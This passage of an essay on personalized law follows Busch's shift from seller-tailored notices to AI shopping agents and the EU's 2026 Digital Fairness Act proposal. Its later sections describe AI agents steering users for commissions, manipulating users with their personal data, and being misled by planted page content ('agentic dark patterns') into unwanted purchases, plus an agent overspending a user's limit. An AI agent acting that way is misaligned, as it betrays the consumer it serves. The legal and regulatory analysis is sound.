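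The state could compensate the losers through taxes and benefits, but he objects that this would turn ordinary customers into recipients of charity. He also worries about stigma. A 25-year-old who is not allowed to buy alcohol, or who needs her parents' consent for every contract, could quickly become isolated.

Supporters of personalized law knew about cross-subsidies from the beginning. Porat and Strahilevitz list them among the objections to their own proposal, and two other contributors to the handbook, Denozza and Maugeri, discuss them under the heading "What's wrong, if anything, with cross-subsidy?" A uniform rule does not ensure that the subsidy goes from rich to poor, and defenders can answer that it is unfair to make a careful poor person pay for a richer person's carelessness.

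Busch does not seem to have replied to Hellgardt's version of the argument, though it applies much less to personalized information than to personalized rights. A consumer who gets a tailored notice has the same right to return goods as everyone else, and a business would probably spread the cost of tailoring over all its customers. An overdraft warning on a phone is also more private than a refusal at a shop counter.

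Personalized notices may still leave other consumers worse off. When everyone gets the same notice, the few who read it carefully can complain, write reviews or alert a consumer association, and the seller may then change the terms for all. If each customer sees a different notice, the careful readers may no longer see the passage that would have alarmed them. Busch's second layer, which keeps the remaining information available on request, reduces this problem only if somebody opens it.

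### Vulnerability as a personal characteristic

Cross-subsidies protect weaker consumers without anyone having to identify them. An alternative is to identify vulnerable consumers and give them more protection, as Busch suggested for overdrafts. Goanta, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, criticizes this approach in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* (2026). Her post is more about the reform of EU consumer law, including the planned Digital Fairness Act, than about Busch's proposals.

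EU law on unfair commercial practices has long distinguished the average consumer from the vulnerable consumer, whom it defines by traits such as age, infirmity or credulity. More recently, scholars have argued that online platforms create vulnerability through profiling and manipulative design, so almost anyone can be vulnerable in some situation. Goanta agrees that platforms have this power. But if vulnerability depends on how a platform treats each user, the law may end up assessing it user by user, and she sees several problems with that.

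Goanta fears that a search for individual vulnerability could draw attention away from the people who most need protection, such as children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills, who need safeguards as groups. Legal certainty is another concern, because businesses would not know what they had to do and lower courts in different member states would reach different answers. She also doubts that profiles can predict a person's susceptibility or future behaviour accurately enough to justify legal consequences for that person.

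Goanta's last criticism is that the debate pays too much attention to technology. Influencers hide that companies pay them, and their followers trust them out of emotional attachment. Redesigning an interface does little to stop this deception. As a more practical step, she points to the Court of Justice's *Compass Banca* judgment, which she reads as lowering the diligence that the law expects of the average consumer, a change that helps all consumers without requiring profiles of them.

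Busch does not appear to have answered Goanta either. His 2019 essay partly addresses accuracy, since he wanted businesses to improve their notices through feedback and authorities to audit the data. Goanta's doubts about prediction hardly affect the existing German overdraft rule, which uses only the balance and the length of time, both recorded facts that a bank knows for certain. They count heavily against adding extraversion, which would have to be predicted. To protect groups, a legislator could keep uniform safeguards and add personalized information to them. But her point about dishonest sellers stands, because a personalized notice is only useful if it comes from a business that is trying to comply.

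### What a rule leaves out

Goanta's and Hellgardt's posts came out of a conference that Busch and Hellgardt organized in Berlin on 31 October and 1 November 2025. It was a joint event of two research programmes funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, Hellgardt's on regulatory instruments and Busch's "Granular Society – Granular Law?" Speakers discussed equality as a legal principle, then the social trends that put it under pressure, and then case studies.

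In the conference title, "The Law between Singularity and Equality", "singularity" means each person's uniqueness. The word comes from the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, who writes of a "crisis of universality" in modern society. Munaretto (2023), in *Das Recht der Singularitäten* ("The law of singularities"), had already applied the contrast between singularity and universality to legal thought. He describes how general laws and equality before the law protect individuals from arbitrary treatment, and how a rival way of thinking now challenges both.

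Equality alone does not settle the dispute over personalized law. Busch and Hellgardt note in *The Law between Singularity and Equality* that the law must treat equal cases equally and unequal cases unequally. A supporter of finer rules can therefore argue that crude categories violate equality, because they treat a prudent seventeen-year-old and a reckless one alike.

Busch and Hellgardt add an argument about freedom: a rule that ignores some facts about a person protects her privacy. In their view, the blindfold in the traditional image of Justice therefore stands for freedom as well as equality. They write that the law has good reasons to regulate only one particular aspect of a situation. With a fixed age of majority, for example, a shopkeeper who wants to know whether a customer can make a binding contract has to ask for her date of birth, but he has no reason to investigate her judgment,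 her spending habits or her family.

This is a considerable change from the view Busch and De Franceschi took in 2018, that rules left facts out because people could not process them and that better computers would let the law include more. If leaving facts out also protects people, each further distinction does some harm that better computers do not reduce. They may well increase it, because they make the data easier to collect and combine. The best level of detail for a rule could then be much lower than the 2018 argument suggests, even with perfect predictions.

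The tone also changed. In 2019 Busch wrote that the "wave of the future", at least in privacy law, was probably a mix of occasional active choices and personalized defaults applied by virtual assistants. In 2026 he and Hellgardt use the same phrase for personalized law in general, but attribute the prediction to "some commentators". Their text is a short introduction, and Hellgardt is a sceptic, so it may not show exactly where Busch himself now stands. The concern was not wholly new to him either, as he had worried in 2019 that personalized law might trade individual fairness against privacy.

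Busch and Hellgardt do not say which facts a rule should ignore, though that is probably the hardest part of the question. Busch has not given up on personalization. In his contribution to the conference series, he looks to AI agents to make it work.

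## AI agents that tailor information for their users (2019 to 2026)

Most of Busch's 2019 essay is about businesses that study their customers and decide what to tell them. He also sketches an alternative in which the customer's own software selects the information. He introduced this idea for privacy, where he doubted that even well-tailored notices would be enough because people would still have to keep making decisions about their data. Psychologists have found that making repeated decisions wears down self-control ("decision fatigue").

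### Privacy assistants

In the system he described, smart buildings and other connected devices publish machine-readable notices of which data they collect and why. A personal assistant on the user's phone responds for her based on her stored preferences. Suppose an office building tracks visitors' phones both to control the heating and to sell advertising. Her assistant might accept the first use and opt out of the second without interrupting her. Occasionally it would ask her to decide, to check that its settings still matched her wishes. He expected privacy law to use this mix of automatic defaults and occasional active choices.

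An earlier attempt at something similar had failed. In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, produced the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). It let a browser read a website's privacy policy, compare it with the user's preferences and help her avoid sites that did not meet them. Busch thinks P3P probably came too early, and that it failed largely because industry did not take part. P3P only worked if websites published their policies in the right format, and they had little incentive to do so because it could lead visitors to avoid their sites.

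An assistant also needs information about what its user wants. For this, Busch relied on a 2017 study of privacy preferences by Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues, which used only three answers per user to predict the others. Its 88% accuracy is good for such a short questionnaire, but if that figure carried over from survey questions to real requests, an assistant that handled 50 requests a day would get about six of them wrong. The user can reverse a mistaken refusal, but data is hard to take back once the assistant has shared it. It would therefore make sense to ask the user for an active choice only when a request is sensitive or doubtful.

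### From the seller's profile to the buyer's agent

In *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, Busch (2025) asks whether EU consumer law is ready for AI agents, which can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. He calls agents that shop for people "Custobots". His main point is that consumer law is human-centric, because it assumes that a human makes the buying decision. He also offers first thoughts on a consumer law that would work for both humans and machines.

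Busch connected AI agents with personalized law in a post on the Oxford Business Law Blog in March 2026. *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* argues that information overload is a problem of human readers. Agents can process far more text than people and pick out the parts that matter to a particular user. Busch leaves open whether agents have human-like biases.

Until then, he writes, supporters of personalized disclosure had relied on traders or regulators to tailor the information (supply-side personalization). Agents would let consumers and their own software tailor it instead (demand-side personalization).

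In Busch's 2019 example of travel insurance, the card company searches a customer's payments for trips to Libya and then highlights the exclusion of that country. In a demand-side version, the insurer publishes all its exclusions in the same form for everyone. The customer's agent, which has access to her calendar, finds a flight to Tripoli next month and notifies her that the policy won't cover the trip. The insurer learns nothing about her travels. The agent may also have information that a shop cannot easily get, such as that she is using her office computer to buy software for her home computer.

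This removes much of the enforcement problem on the seller's side. All customers get the same information again, so a consumer association or a competitor can compare it with what the law requires. It also partly answers Endicott's objection that law must consist of general norms, because the seller's duty is a general rule that anyone can read. Strictly speaking, only the advice would be personalized, not the law. Busch comes close to saying this when he writes that agents may achieve the aims of personalized disclosures "through a different institutional design".

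Somebody still has to check how information is selected, and the agent now does the selecting. The privacy problem moves to the agent too. A shop has a record of what a customer bought from it, but an agent with access to her calendar and email may have more information about her than any shop does.

### Fewer disclosures or more

Busch considers two ways lawmakers could respond. They could relax disclosure duties for purchases made through agents, on the ground that an agent can gather information from reviews, comparison websites, expert reports and online media. Or they could require sellers to provide more information than they do today, in a detailed, structured form designed for machines. He calls such legal information "agentic disclosures".

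He prefers the second option, because the first would shift risk to consumers. What a consumer learned would depend largely on the quality of her agent, which she might be unable to judge. One could add that some facts are hard to find anywhere else. A reviewer can report that a jacket is warm, but usually not how long the manufacturer will keep spare parts for it.

The failure of P3P also supports the second option. A modern agent can read ordinary text, so it depends less on special formats than a browser did in 2002, but it still needs sellers to publish the information. A legal duty to publish would secure the participation that P3P lacked.

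Busch's worry about inequality is a weaker argument for his choice, because it applies to both options. Detailed data would help people with good agents most and wouldn't help people without an agent. He accepts that such disclosures would be counterproductive for human readers, so the law would also have to keep a short notice for them. The EU's Digital Services Act already combines the two by requiring providers of online services to write their terms and conditions in plain language and also publish them in a machine-readable format. The second option does have the advantage that even a cheap agent would have the full data, and outsiders could compare an agent's advice with that data.

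One of Busch's examples is the digital product passport, which the EU introduced in its Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation. The passport contains data on a product's materials, manufacture, sustainability, repair and recycling. In March 2026 he expected it to become mandatory for various product categories between 2026 and 2030. Few shoppers would read all this data, but an agent could turn it into a recommendation that fits the user's habits and views on sustainability.

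The following example is invented because Busch does not work through one. A woman shopping for a winter jacket has told her agent that she wants recycled material. The agent also has her address and past orders.

| Data in the passport | What the agent knows about her | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fabric is 70% recycled | She wants at least 50% | The jacket stays on the list |
| Spare zips available for 8 years | She buys a new jacket about every 10 years | The agent mentions the gap |
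| Only the maker's own workshops do repairs | The nearest one is 200 km away | The agent warns her that she would have to post the jacket |
| Details of the dyeing process | Nothing relevant | The agent leaves them out |

She would then read two sentences instead of the whole passport: the jacket has enough recycled material, but she would have to send it away for repairs, and after eight years she might not get a new zip.

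Each step can go wrong. The manufacturer may have overstated the recycled share, which the agent cannot discover from the passport alone. The customer may buy a jacket every ten years but keep the old ones for much longer. She might also have cared about the dye if she had known what was in it. A seller's personalized notice can fail in the same way by leaving out something she doesn't know she needs. With an agent, she can at least ask follow-up questions, if it acts on her behalf.

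### Agents with divided loyalties

One of the main concerns in Busch's later paper, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), is whether it does. The paper develops ideas from a May 2026 meeting of policymakers and stakeholders at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members are companies, regulators and universities.

According to the paper's disclosure, its series received support, input or both from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE discusses drafts in the series at closed meetings with its corporate members, national regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. It states that the views are the author's alone. These companies have a stake in how the EU regulates agents, and they would probably welcome Busch's warning that unclear rules may keep providers out of Europe. But Apple and Microsoft are less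 likely to welcome his warning that an agent built into a device's operating system could become the main or even the only channel for a consumer's purchases.

A company that provides an agent has a conflict of interest if it also sells its own products or takes money from other sellers, because it may then have a reason to steer users towards those products or sellers. Busch points out that search engines already have to meet some transparency requirements for their rankings, whereas an agent's decision process is usually opaque to its user. The user may be unable to tell whether a recommendation reflects her wishes or a commission. Busch suggests that providers may need a legal duty of "loyalty by design" and a duty to disclose any commercial relationships that could influence the agent.

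The disclosure required by this remedy has to reach the user directly, because a disloyal agent can hardly be relied on to warn her about itself. But users already ignore notices, so the remedy has to rely mainly on the duty of loyalty. An authority could test whether an agent meets that duty by giving it the same request many times and changing only which seller pays a commission. The agent would fail if its recommendations changed with the commission. This kind of algorithm audit would probably be easier than auditing thousands of sellers, because there are likely to be far fewer agents than shops.

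### Manipulation by agents and of agents

An agent with access to its user's purchases, appointments, playlists and emails could also manipulate her more effectively than a website can. Busch finds some protection in existing law. EU rules on ranking transparency are technology-neutral, so they probably cover an agent's recommendations. Other rules apply only if the agent counts as an online platform, which is uncertain. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems, but he finds the provision vague, and nobody has yet tested it on shopping agents.

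Sellers may also try to manipulate the agents, though agents might protect consumers from "dark patterns", design tricks that many websites use to exploit human weaknesses. For instance, a countdown clock creates false urgency, and "confirm shaming" makes people feel guilty about refusing an offer. Busch presumes that guilt does not work on agents, and thinks they may also be more resistant to nagging and countdowns. But research on whether language models share human decision biases is inconclusive, and he advises policymakers to treat the benefit as "plausible but unproven".

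The caution seems right, and it matters for his larger argument. An agent that ignores a countdown timer may still react to the order of a shop's listings or the wording of a description. These would distort its advice even if it had read every disclosure correctly. A useful experiment would give agents the same products and instructions, vary only the presentation, and measure how often their choices changed.

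Busch also describes "agentic dark patterns", in which dishonest traders or hackers place material on a page that means nothing to a human visitor but misleads the agent. The agent might then buy something its user doesn't want, or give away her data. The EU wrote its rules on unfair practices to protect people from having their biases exploited, and Busch questions whether the rules will still work when the target is a machine.

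Busch also finds that EU consumer law gives little guidance on who bears the loss when an agent makes an expensive mistake, whether because of an attack or an ordinary malfunction. If a user sets a limit of €100 for a hotel room and the agent books one for €300, the loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider or the hotel. The general right to withdraw from online purchases would not help the user, because it doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for fixed dates. Busch asks whether existing law on unauthorized payments and defective digital content offers enough protection, but he does not propose his own rule for dividing such losses.

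### Buttons that an agent never sees

Much of EU consumer law concerns what appears on a screen. An online shop must have a buyer explicitly acknowledge her duty to pay, typically by clicking a clearly labelled button, and a newer rule requires it to provide an online way to withdraw from the contract. Some AI agents click through websites as a person would, while others exchange data and commands directly with the seller's computer through an application programming interface (API). Agents that use an API never encounter a button or a prominent notice, so Busch considers it structurally impossible to comply with such rules in their case.

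Busch asks whether the law should require equivalents for AI agents, such as a "withdrawal API" alongside the withdrawal button. A consumer would tell her agent to cancel, the agent would send a standard command to the seller's system, and the system would presumably have to confirm it. It is harder to say whether an agent can acknowledge the duty to pay on its user's behalf or whether she must confirm the purchase herself.

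Busch would go further in the long run and build legal duties into the technical standards that agents and shops use to communicate, which he calls "compliance by protocol". If a standard blocked a purchase until the seller supplied the required information, enforcement would be largely automatic. Busch had earlier called the hope of perfect enforcement a false promise, but it is more plausible here because a program can check that a field contains a price or a date, though it cannot as easily check that the information is true.

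Busch wants to take this step only once it is clearer which standards will prevail. Even so, he thinks the EU is now more likely to act too late, as he believes it did with online platforms, than too early. He would also make the rules depend on how much the human does. If a person reviews each purchase, fairly light protection may be enough. If the agent buys on its own, the law should set stricter design requirements and perhaps mandatory "circuit-breakers", such as requiring the user to confirm again above a certain price.

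### The Digital Fairness Act

In a 2025 paper, Busch argued that the EU should start on this in the Digital Fairness Act, its planned reform of consumer law. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarizes his warning that the act might be outdated on arrival if it did not take account of agents. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) adds that he was concerned about both consumers and legal certainty for businesses that rely on agents.

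On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

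The proposal does cover AI agents. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* ("The European Commission has presented its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act"), describes the relevant provisions, Articles 26 and 27. They concern automated systems that conclude contracts for consumers. When a consumer first uses such a system, she must actively choose one of three settings:

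- she confirms every contract;
- she confirms only certain contracts, according to her own criteria, such as a maximum price;
- she confirms nothing, and the agent concludes contracts alone.

The user can change the setting at any time. When the agent asks for her approval, it must first show her basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

Dolejš also reports that the Commission's impact assessment refers to Busch's work on agents, and that Busch considers these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. A duty to provide information is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents", which matches Busch's concern about conflicts of interest.

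The proposal only partly addresses some of his other questions. The third setting seems to rest on the assumption that a contract can be valid without human confirmation. The price limit in the second resembles his circuit-breaker, but it is optional and the consumer chooses it. It is less certain that the proposal would protect the agents themselves. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The text refers to consumers, though a court might hold that tricking a consumer's agent also distorts the consumer's behaviour.

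The rules on agents that Dolejš describes give users control over their agents, but do not require agentic disclosures, in which sellers would publish richer data for those agents. Many of the EU's information duties for online purchases are in the Consumer Rights Directive, which the Commission wants to amend through a separate proposal to simplify consumer law. That proposal seems unlikely to require longer disclosures, even ones that only machines would read.

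The proposal's rule for sellers who profile their customers resembles the business side of Busch's double opt-in, in that the duty depends on what the business already knows. It restricts personalized prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer belongs to one of these groups. Traders need not process additional personal data to find out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

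Critics have only begun to examine the provisions on agents. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well in this area. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also sets agents aside, but she objects that the act as a whole leaves too much to users. For addictive features such as autoplay, the act mostly requires companies to provide an off switch, and she fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate.

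Her objection could also apply to the choice of settings. A new user who wants to get started may pick full autonomy without much thought, just as people accept cookies to reach a page. That one quick decision would replace all the later ones, and the user's protection would then depend on how well the law controlled the agent.
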